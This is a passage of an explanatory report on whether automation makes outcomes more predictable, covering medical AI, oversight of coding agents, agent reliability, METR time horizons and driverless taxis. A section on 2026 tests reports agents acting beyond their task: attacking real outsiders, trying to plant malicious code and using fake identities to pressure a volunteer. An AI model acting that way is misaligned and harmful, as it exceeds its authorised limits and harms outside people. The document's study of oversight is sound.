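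The examinations with AI give a further reason for doubt, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, a lower rate than before the software arrived, although the difference could be due to chance. Randomised trials usually find that such software raises detection. Either the doctors had become less careful even when the software was on, or the patients or the workload had changed in a way that lowered detection both with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues prefer the explanation that exposure to AI had made the doctors worse, and suggest that this could have exaggerated the software's benefit in earlier trials, but their data can't rule out a change in patients or workload.

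Even if AI caused the drop, lack of practice is an unlikely reason. After AI was introduced, the doctors still did about four fifths as many unassisted examinations as before. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced people would hardly change in a few months. They use this to dismiss an unrelated decline over time, but it is an equally strong argument against a loss of skill from the software. They suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, which is closer to complacency than to a loss of skill. They cite an experiment in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected computer support.

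The distinction matters for forecasting because a doctor who has stopped paying attention may recover as soon as the hospital points this out, while one who has lost a skill needs practice to regain it and may keep getting worse until then. Comparing two three-month periods can't show whether detection was still falling, had levelled off or later recovered.

Other research does little to settle the question. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, finds direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study, and lists seasonal variation among other possible explanations for that study's result. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, another 2026 review, calls the evidence inconsistent because a prospective trial found that doctors became neither better nor worse. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish study, told *Scientific American*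 that more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

A real loss of skill would still make joint outcomes harder to forecast, because routine results would not show it. The Polish centres could measure a change only because the software was off on some days.

### Supervising AI agents

AI agents carry out series of actions, such as editing files and running programs, and a person can step in at each one. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for permission before each action by default. Users could instead approve everything automatically and interrupt when they saw a problem.

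In a study published in February 2026, Anthropic researchers analysed millions of interactions with the company's agents. According to *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, a summary of the study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that users reached the higher rate after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same range, users went from interrupting the agent in 5% of turns to 9%, where a turn is the work the agent does between messages from the user.

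The rise in interruptions suggests that users had moved from checking each step to watching for trouble, whereas fewer approvals alone would look like complacency. Part of the rise could come from automatic approval itself, because users who turn it on can no longer stop a bad action by refusing permission and have to interrupt instead. If this explained the whole rise, and both kinds of session had the same number of turns, users would have to interrupt about 1% of turns in ordinary sessions and 21% in automatic ones to produce the two averages. A difference that large seems unlikely, so something else probably changed as well.

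The change may have causes other than vigilance. Experienced users may set harder tasks, on which the agent goes wrong more often. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints part of the study, adds that some users may just be adjusting the default settings because they prefer more independence. To tell vigilance from complacency, researchers would need to know whether users interrupted when the agent was making a mistake, which can't be determined from the frequency of interruptions alone, just as it can't from override rates.

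Anthropic's later figures on approvals are less reassuring. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. That could be reasonable if nearly all the requests are harmless, so the company also ran a test. A research firm paid 1,053 testers to do coding work with the agent, and partway through each session the text of one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

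The decline looks like complacency within a single session, though tiredness may contribute. Testers who click quickly also reach their fiftieth request sooner, so they may make up more of the later data, which could explain some of the decline. The testers worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so they may have been less careful than programmers with their own files at risk.

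As testers refuse less often, their responses become easier to predict. The best possible Brier score for forecasting whether a tester will refuse falls from 0.14 when 17% refuse to 0.05 when 5% do. If a user approves everything, their response is perfectly predictable and the joint outcome depends entirely on the agent.

Users still supervise to some extent. They reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. They may often do so because they want something different, not because they have spotted an error, but they evidently read the plans. This supports the idea that people move their attention from single steps to larger decisions. That shift would also make it harder for them to catch a harmful step in a plan they have approved.

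Users' behaviour was still changing in the summer of 2026. In June, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules letting the agent run certain commands without asking. The share was growing by about a percentage point a week, a rate it can't sustain for much more than a year before reaching 100%. From 14 August, an automated check would by default replace the user in reviewing each action in new sessions on several of the company's plans. One such decision by a supplier may matter more to a forecaster than years of gradual change in users' habits.

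All these figures come from the company that sells the agent, and it published the later ones to justify the new default. The recruiter experiment offers some independent support for the general pattern, since its participants also spent less time checking a system they knew was more accurate. But it involved single recommendations, so it can't show whether people who stop approving each step become good at noticing problems in a long task.

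### Screeners who caught a faulty score

People can use a system regularly and still resist its errors, as staff did at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. These workers decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016, a tool used public records to give most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. It labelled the most serious cases as mandatory investigations, although a worker could decline one with a supervisor's approval. The county later discovered that a technical fault had entered some of the data wrongly, often as zeros, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score.

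De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% when the correct score was higher, and around 30% otherwise. The results of the investigations suggest this was right, since social workers opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range. Workers also investigated 66% of all cases that carried the mandatory label, but 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They were worse at spotting that a displayed score was too high when it was outside the top range.

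The workers did use the score, although workers who ignored it and judged each family on other information would have produced a similar pattern. After the tool arrived, they investigated 71% of the cases whose correct score qualified for the mandatory label, up from 58%, while the overall rate of investigation stayed at about 45%. The increase lasted until the study period ended in December 2017, so these workers, unlike the Kentucky judges, did not return to their old habits in that time. The need for a supervisor's approval may have helped sustain the change.

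The study doesn't measure whether the workers got better at catching errors over those 17 months. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers succeeded partly because they could still read the original records, which contained the correct information, and had time to do so. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Like the later plant operators in Bainbridge's argument, staff who start with a score on the screen may never learn to read the records well enough to doubt the score. If so, a forecast based on the first generation of users would overestimate how well the next generation catches errors.

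## How consistent AI systems are when they work alone

If staff no longer catch a system's errors, an organisation may decide to let the system make decisions alone. Differences between people and changes in their habits then no longer affect the outcomes, but nobody can stop a bad result before it takes effect. Outcomes become easier to predict only if the system gives consistent results.

A fixed rule gives the same result for the same input. Under the sentencing guidelines, for example, the same facts led to the same sentencing range, no matter who calculated it. But an AI agent that runs on a language model may complete a task on one attempt and fail at it on another, even if nobody has changed anything.

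### Repeated runs of the same task

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same input should always produce the same output.

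In practice the output can still vary. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and the order may depend on how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses. The agent may then open a different file, and everything it does afterwards may differ too.

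To measure how much this matters, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models did 26 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight booking, and 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involved browsing the web and working with files. Each model did every task five times, at temperature zero where its supplier allowed that. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the consistency score for a task is

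(2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p)

An agent that gets the same result in all five runs scores 1. If one run differs, the score falls to 0.36, and if two differ, it falls to 0.04. With only five runs, an agent whose results were decided by coin toss would still average 0.2, so the scores slightly overstate consistency.

Consistency was low for all the models, and the newest ones were not reliably better on both sets of tasks. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task and so vary more between runs. The formula may also explain this, because it gives a weak model that fails all five times the same score of 1 as a model that succeeds all five times.

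Other aspects of reliability improved more. Newer models' stated confidence is closer to their actual success rates, which helps a forecaster even when results vary. But if a model states 70% confidence for every task and succeeds at 70% of them, its confidence doesn't help identify the failures. On the general-assistant tasks, models had not become noticeably better at assigning higher confidence to their successes than to their failures. Many models also remained sensitive to wording, so "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" might lead to different results.

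Rabanser and colleagues found moderate gains in overall reliability on the customer-service tasks and hardly any on the others, perhaps because customer service is more structured. They used only one set of tools and instructions for each set of tasks, so other agents built on the same models might be more consistent.

### Length of unsupervised work

Variation matters more when an agent takes many steps without supervision. If each step has a 99% chance of going right and any error ruins the task, the agent completes about 90% of ten-step tasks but only 37% of hundred-step tasks. Real agents do better than this when they can test and repair their work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) attributes much of the growth in agents' abilities to their becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

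The ten levels of automation don't distinguish agents by how much work they do between reports. An agent that reports after editing one file and an agent that reports after a whole project are both at level 7, because they act first and inform the person afterwards. But the person can correct the first agent before its errors build up. The amount of work between reports is therefore a form of autonomy separate from the level of automation.

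The best-known measure of the length of task an agent can manage is the time horizon, from the American research organisation METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time, t:

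chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)^b]

The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the expected success rate is 80%. Both horizons measure difficulty by how long a task would take a human, and the agent usually works several times faster.

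For a forecaster who knows only the chance of success, p, the best possible Brier score is the variance of the outcome, p(1 − p):

| Chance of success | Variance |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 |
| 80% | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.16 |
| 5% | 0.05 |

As tasks get longer, the outcome becomes harder to predict up to the 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Beyond that length, the outcome becomes easier to predict again, because the agent fails more and more often until it nearly always fails.

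An agent can improve and become less predictable at the same time. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks at the company that agents completed unaided rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the variance of the outcome rose from 0.18 to 0.25 for the shorter tasks and from 0.11 to 0.23 for the longer ones. A manager who assumed that the agent would fail to complete a shorter task unaided would have been right 77% of the time in March but only 54% of the time in October.

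An agent's success is easier to predict when the kind of task is known. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. If a team assigned the three kinds equally often, knowing the kind of each task would improve the best possible Brier score for predicting success from 0.25 to 0.19.

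An agent with a 50% success rate overall can also be consistent on many individual tasks. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks about as long as its 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A forecaster who knew which group a task belonged to would be uncertain only about the mixed third, so the best possible score would be at most 0.25 ÷ 3, or about 0.08. Most of the unpredictability thus came from differences between tasks rather than between runs. Six runs per task may not reveal all the variation, since an agent with a 90% chance of success on a task would succeed all six times about half the time. Still, a company that repeatedly gives an agent the same kinds of tasks could learn a good deal from its records.

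### The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons

A simple model of how agents fail can be tested against METR's figures. Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal error in every hour's worth of work. Its chance of success then halves each time the task gets longer by one 50% horizon, and the ratio of the horizons follows:

80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon = ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 = 0.32

In May 2026, METR published results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, estimating its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. If the failure rate were constant, the 80% horizon would be at least 5 hours, but METR estimated it at 3 hours 6 minutes. The table shows what each version implies if the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours.

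| Length of task in human time | Success with a constant failure rate | Success on a curve through METR's two figures |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 98% | 95% |
| 3 hours 6 minutes | 87% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 48 hours | 13% | 28% |

The agent fails more often on short tasks, and less often on very long ones, than a constant failure rate would predict. This pattern would appear if some tasks had higher failure rates than others. If half of the tasks had a failure rate ten times that of the other half, the predicted 80% horizon would be 3.9 hours instead of 5.2. GPT-5's results fit this explanation, since on most tasks near its horizon it either succeeded in every run or failed in every run. An agent may also make its worst mistakes early, for example by choosing the wrong approach, so that a run that starts well becomes less likely to fail. Under both explanations, task length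 predicts the result less well than the constant-rate model implies. For work that needs 80% reliability, the relevant limit is the measured 80% horizon of 3 hours rather than the 50% horizon of 16 hours.

The size of the gap is very uncertain. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it used, and if the true 50% horizon is longer, the gap is wider. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimates are uncertain because METR has few very long tasks, it often has to estimate how long those tasks take humans, and the best agents already solve most of the tasks.

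The shape of the curve is also an assumption. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. Difficulty for AI hardly changed across tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily with task length outside that range. The 3 and 16 hours are both outside it, so the flat part of the curve doesn't explain the gap. It does make the 95% in the table's top row doubtful. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would need many more very short tasks.

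METR has since extended its tests in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). The update's full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The figures for Mythos Preview come from the older set of tasks.

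AI systems seem to succeed less often on real work. Mythos Preview was expected to succeed 80% of the time on METR tasks about three hours long, while half a year later OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that were two to four hours long. The models and the ways of judging success differ, but Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the difference is general. He says that, according to OpenAI's data, the length of real research tasks at which AI succeeds 80% of the time is far below what METR's trend implies, and that the gap is growing. METR accepts that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. They have clear goals and can be scored by computer, and Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that mistakes have severe consequences in few of them.

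### Bias and variance in agents' errors

A success rate doesn't show whether an agent's failures resemble one another. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied this by splitting errors into bias² and variance, which is the noise² in Kahneman and colleagues' formula. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". The higher it is, the less a model's failures on a question resemble one another.

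Hägele and colleagues tested several models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance, which the researchers call incoherence. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this. To check, the researchers compared runs of the same question and found substantially more incoherence in the longer half of the runs, although accuracy was similar in both halves. This doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes the variation, because a run that has gone wrong may also take longer to finish. When the researchers gave models a larger budget for reasoning, incoherence usually fell slightly.

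Researchers compared Qwen3 models of different sizes to see whether more capable models are more consistent. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, the share of error due to variance also fell as model size increased. On the hardest questions, that share stayed the same or rose, though this trend was noisy.

Variance can fall even as its share of the error rises. Suppose a small model has a bias² of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a large one has a bias² of 0.12 and a variance of 0.08. The large model has less variance, but variance makes up 40% of its error, compared with 25% for the small one. Hägele and colleagues found something similar when they trained models of different sizes on an artificial problem, where larger models reduced bias faster than variance. So the larger model is more accurate and steadier, but its remaining failures are harder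 to anticipate from earlier ones. A doctor who has learned where the small model goes wrong would find less of a pattern in the large model's mistakes.

The models in these experiments date from 2025, and the larger models in one family may not behave like newer models in general. But Rabanser and colleagues, who included models from 2026, also found that greater capability did not reliably bring greater consistency. Greater capability often improves consistency on easy or structured tasks, though the evidence is mixed for hard and open-ended ones.

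Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers from one model reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but left the bias unchanged. For yes-or-no questions, an organisation can take a majority vote instead. If each answer is independent and has an 80% chance of being right, a vote of five is right 94% of the time. If each has a 30% chance, the vote is right only 16% of the time. In both cases the vote is easier to predict than a single answer, even though in the second it is usually wrong.

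Voting is much less practical when an agent acts in the world, because five copies of the agent can each propose a diagnosis for a patient but can't each send that patient home and then compare the results.

### Unsanctioned actions in the 2026 tests

So far, success and failure have meant only whether an agent completed its task. An agent may also do something nobody asked for while working on the task, and a forecast of its success rate would not cover that.

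In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to test hacking skills, using seven models and 122 runs in all. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 of those runs, in which agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test, directed at real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer to approve it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

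The rate differed a lot between models. Seventeen of the actions came from Claude Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This implies that 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included such actions (21%), compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) and none of the 44 runs with the other five models. The overall figure of 8% therefore depends heavily on how many times AISI ran each model.

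The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages and login details that later agents found and used. Ten incidents that influence one another give less information about the underlying rate of incidents than ten independent ones would.

AISI tested the agents under conditions that ordinary users don't meet. It had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and deliberately given the agents internet access. Scientific American notes that the agents did not break out of their test environment. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by the intended route. AISI had not explicitly told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and some did not, even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. The faulty prompts therefore explain only part of this behaviour.

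These tests show that some models can carry on unsanctioned activity over many steps without anyone telling them to deceive people. They don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use, and 8% would be a bad estimate. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agents treated the situation as fictional. It found no clear sign of similar activity outside tests, but that doesn't rule out a low rate. If it happened in one run in 100,000, a service with a million runs a day would have about ten cases daily.

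The trend was better on the customer-service tasks, which are closer to ordinary use. Rabanser and colleagues found that the newest models broke rules much less often than older ones, and that most violations were mild. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. An AI model judged the violations, which adds some error.

### Short tasks with automatic checks

Supporters of full automation can reply that much of this evidence comes from tasks near the limit of what agents can do, or from deliberately permissive tests. Many businesses need something simpler, such as copying invoice details into a database. Supporters argue that newer models are already highly repeatable on short tasks that a computer can check, and that good engineering can remove most of the remaining variation.

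One way to make an agent more consistent is to let it choose among fixed tools. For example, a payroll agent that has to work out tax can call an ordinary program that always gives the same answer for the same figures. The agent might write the program itself. Once somebody has tested the program, the company can run it every month as a fixed rule, without the language model.

Another way is to check each result automatically and let the agent try again if it fails. Suppose an agent has the pattern METR found with GPT-5 and succeeds half the time on each task in the mixed third. With a perfect check and up to five attempts, its success rate on those tasks rises from 50% to 97%. For a forecaster who knows which group each task belongs to, the best possible Brier score improves from 0.08 to 0.01. The agent still fails the tasks it always fails, but the check identifies them, so the company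 can give them to a person.

Letting an agent retry until its answer passes a check works well when the check is accurate, but retries can make a weak check dangerous. If the agent always gets a task wrong and the check accepts one wrong answer in ten, a single attempt has a 10% chance of passing. With up to five attempts, each with an independent 10% chance, the chance that a wrong answer passes rises to 41%. When one does, the company using the agent sees that the task passed and has no reason to look further.

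Many valuable tasks can't be checked accurately. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. The reply therefore applies much better to routine, checkable work than to research or management.

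Better models should gradually be able to do more tasks alone. METR's earlier results suggested that the time horizon doubles about every four months. If that continued and the curve for Mythos Preview kept its shape, the success rate on a 16-hour task would rise from 50% to about 76% in eight months and 91% in sixteen, and the variance would fall from 0.25 to 0.08. But users who doubled the length of the tasks they assigned each time the horizon doubled would still see about half of them fail.

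## When more automation reduces unpredictability

Users who want fewer failures can give an agent only the tasks it nearly always completes, even once it can attempt longer ones. Whether other kinds of automation make outcomes easier to predict depends on similar choices. On the evidence so far, raising the level of automation is likely to make outcomes more predictable if the system works within known limits, its failures are rare enough given the harm they do, and nobody has to take over at short notice. It also helps if people can detect and reverse the system's errors, and if the software and its surroundings change slowly. An organisation can check most of these conditions before it raises the level.

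### The validity envelope

A system's limits help a forecaster only if somebody has worked out where they lie. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines the validity envelope with two numbers. The floor, ω, is the lowest acceptable average result. The ceiling, σ, is the highest acceptable average penalty for the forecasts, for example a Brier score. The envelope is the largest set of cases, E*, for which

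average expected result in E* ≥ ω and average forecast penalty in E* ≤ σ

The floor on performance rules out a system that predictably fails, and the ceiling on unpredictability rules out one that does well on average but fails in ways nobody can foresee.

Suppose the sepsis software is right for 99% of 700 easy cases and 70% of 300 hard ones, and a forecaster can tell the two kinds apart. The expected penalty, p(1 − p), is 0.0099 for an easy case and 0.21 for a hard one. All 1,000 cases together meet an accuracy floor of 90%, because the software is right for 90.3% of them. But their average penalty is 0.070, so a ceiling of 0.05 on the average penalty excludes some cases. The largest set that meets both limits contains the 700 easy cases and 175 of the hard ones.

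Those 175 patients fall inside the envelope only because the easy cases improve the averages. A hospital that followed the definition literally would let the software treat them, with a 30% chance of error for each. Requiring every recognisable kind of case to meet both limits separately would be safer, and would leave only the easy cases. The hospital also needs a reject rule to keep the software from acting on cases outside the envelope, and the rule works only if something identifies those cases in time.

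### Driverless taxis inside their limits

Driverless taxis are a good test because the car does all the driving and never hands control to a passenger. Waymo's own crash figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. They had about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured somebody, where human drivers would have had about 58.

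The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the same areas, including drunk and drowsy drivers. Waymo takes the human crashes from police records, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also adjusts for the estimated 32% that go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. But the average local driver is easier to beat than a sober, attentive one, and Waymo says the data for comparing its cars with sober, attentive drivers are hard to get.

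An outside estimate supports this. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the cars had 4% more than human drivers. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates, and this evidence covers only Waymo.

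Waymo's injury-crash rate is also more predictable from city to city than the human rate. It ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, so a forecast of 0.67, the overall rate, for every city would be at most 22% too low or 29% too high. The human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, and the same method would be up to 44% too low or 93% too high. Differences in how often people report crashes in each place may explain part of the human spread, but a gap this large fits the view that software drives more uniformly than people do.

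### Driverless taxis outside their limits

The cars have been much less dependable on freeways. Waymo started using California freeways in November 2025, stopped in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and returned in July (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). On 5 November, three of its cars entered another closed construction zone, near Burlingame. The next day, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other markets too. Later that month it issued two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its vehicles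 (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

None of this contradicts the crash figures, because the human figures exclude freeways and Waymo says the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries. But Waymo had twice judged that its cars could handle freeways, and both times it learned otherwise from cars that were already carrying passengers.

*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Engadget, 2026) reports that heavy rain flooded streets in the city on 18 November, and that some cars stopped in the water and blocked traffic before Waymo paused the service. Everyone can see that something is wrong when a car stops like this, which is how Bainbridge wanted automation to fail, whereas a car that drives on into a closed lane may give its operator no warning. Rain is also easier to write into a reject rule than a lane that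 a road crew closed an hour ago, because a company can read the forecast and pause service across a whole city in advance.

### Rare failures, rescue and repair

More automation makes losses easier to predict when the failure rate is below the threshold calculated earlier. That threshold depends heavily on how much worse the failures become. Variance grows with the square of the loss, so a failure that does ten times the damage has to be about a hundred times rarer to add no more to the variance, but only ten times rarer to keep the average harm the same. A serious crash in a driverless taxi does much the same harm as one with a human driver, so having fewer crashes makes the harm from a trip both smaller and easier to predict.

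The condition is hard to verify when the disaster is rare. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with 95% confidence takes about three million cases without a disaster. A taxi fleet can complete that many trips, but a hospital treats too few sepsis patients. One fault can also stop a hundred cars at once, as in Wuhan, and the damage grows with the size of the fleet.

Cars that don't need a person to take over quickly avoid the slow and variable handovers that researchers found in partly automated cars. Driverless services still use remote staff, though, and many cars can request help at once, as they did in the San Francisco blackout. Suppose 1,000 cars each need two minutes of help once every 100 hours. That makes 20 minutes of work an hour, which one person can handle. If 300 of the cars request help within ten minutes, they create ten hours of work, and clearing it in another ten minutes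 would take 60 people.

If people can undo an error, it may cause only a short delay. Suppose a system errs in 2% of cases, and an error delays a case by 50 days if nobody notices it but by one day if somebody corrects it promptly. Without checks, the variance of the delay is 49. If checks catch 90% of the errors, it falls to about 5. Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County had a similar check, because they could compare a faulty score with the original records. Such checks don't help when an error can't be reversed, as in a collision, or when nobody identifies it, as when a bank wrongly rejects a borrower.

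Past results are a good guide only while the system and its surroundings stay much the same, as they seem to have done for Waymo on ordinary streets. IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes for 2021 to 2024. Waymo's own figure is 82%, and about four fifths of the data behind it come from after that period. The methods differ, so the close match is partly luck, but a forecast that the advantage would last would have been right.

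Software updates have been less dependable. Waymo's recall over stopped school buses looked like a single fix for an error shared by every car. Federal investigators have since opened a new query, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations happened after the company said the remedy was in place. Being able to update every car at once therefore doesn't make an error easy to correct. A forecaster should wait for results from the new version before assuming it works.

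### Selective automation

An organisation can also raise the level of automation for only some cases. This example uses the same 1,000 patients and adds a doctor who is right for 88% of both the easy and the hard cases. The table compares three ways of dividing the work. Its last two columns give the average p(1 − p), which is the best Brier score a forecaster can achieve, first for one who knows which cases are hard and then for one who doesn't.

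| Who decides | Correct decisions | Forecaster knows which cases are hard | Forecaster doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor decides everything | 88.0% | 0.106 | 0.106 |
| Software decides everything | 90.3% | 0.070 | 0.088 |
| Software decides easy cases, doctor decides hard ones | 95.7% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

Handing the easy cases to the software reduces the informed forecaster's score from 0.106 to 0.039. Handing over the hard cases as well raises it to 0.070. So in this example, more automation first makes outcomes easier to predict and then harder, even though the software alone is better than the doctor alone on both measures.

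The example assumes that the hospital can recognise the hard cases. Sending a hard case to the doctor lowers the total of p(1 − p) by 0.104, while sending an easy one by mistake raises it by 0.096. Sorting therefore improves on the software alone only if more than about 48% of the cases sent to the doctor are hard. A rule that sends the doctor 80% of the hard cases and 10% of the easy ones is well above this threshold and gives an average p(1 − p) of 0.052. Sending 300 cases at random gives 0.081, which is worse than using the software alone.

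Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025), in *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, tested selective automation with data from an experiment in which people sorted 100 images into ten classes. An AI classified 77 of the images correctly. The researchers took one person per image as the baseline and simulated different ways of using the AI with the same number of people. Accuracy rose by 8.9 percentage points when the AI classified every image and by 11.7 when it advised a person on every image. In the best division of labour, which raised accuracy by 19.5 points, the AI alone classified the 64 images it was most certain about, one person with AI advice classified each of the next 16, and small groups of people without AI classified the 20 hardest.

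The gain depended on people being relatively good at the images the AI found hard. In a subgroup whose strengths and weaknesses resembled the AI's, dividing the work gained 9.1 points, while full automation gained 9.4. People in the full sample also did worse on the images the AI found hard, but by a smaller margin. Dividing the work also had no advantage when the AI was clearly better than the people. Fügener and colleagues fitted the division of labour to the same 100 images on which they tested it, which probably overstates the gain. They also measured accuracy, not predictability.

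The AI's stated certainty was useful for sorting the images, but showing it to participants hardly changed their accuracy. They followed less of the AI's wrong advice, but also slightly less of its right advice. An organisation may therefore do better to use an automatic sorting rule than to ask staff to decide when to delegate.

Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, found another reason to be wary of leaving this sorting to staff. They asked 611 people to predict how much water two imaginary crops would need and let them delegate either prediction to an AI. Participants had a simple rule that worked well for one crop, but the other was much harder to predict. When the AI made systematic errors on the hard crop, people also delegated fewer predictions about the easy one, although the AI was still the best available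 forecaster for it. Errors on the easy crop could instead make people delegate more predictions about the hard one. A doctor who sees the software fail on rare diseases might likewise stop using it for common ones. Automatic sorting also has a weakness, because it needs a reliable signal of difficulty, and the confidence of language-model agents has not become much better at separating their successes from their failures on open-ended tasks.

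The example also assumes that the doctor's accuracy on hard cases stays at 88%. If it falls to 80%, the average p(1 − p) rises from 0.039 to 0.055, and at 70% the doctor adds nothing. The hospital could give the doctor 70 of the easy cases for practice, which would raise the average to 0.045. That would be worthwhile if the doctor's accuracy on hard cases would otherwise fall below about 85%. A better option would be for the doctor to practise on cases that the software also decides, which would take time but wouldn't add errors.

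### Criteria for choosing a level

Published guidance on how much to automate is mostly based on the characteristics of the task. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) is a literature review for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, meant to help organisations choose between three arrangements. In automation, the AI does the task. In augmentation, it advises a person who decides, and in collaboration, the two go back and forth until they reach a decision. Routine work and a need for large scale favour automation. Complexity, uncertainty, high stakes, knowledge that experts can't easily write down and a need to preserve workers' skills favour keeping a person involved. Collaboration suits new problems for which neither side has a ready answer.

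Irons and colleagues turned these criteria into a scoring rubric and tried it on three scientific tasks, including annotating genomes. They didn't test whether following the resulting recommendations led to better or more predictable results. The criteria can also conflict, for example when a hospital has a million scans to read and each mistake may be fatal.

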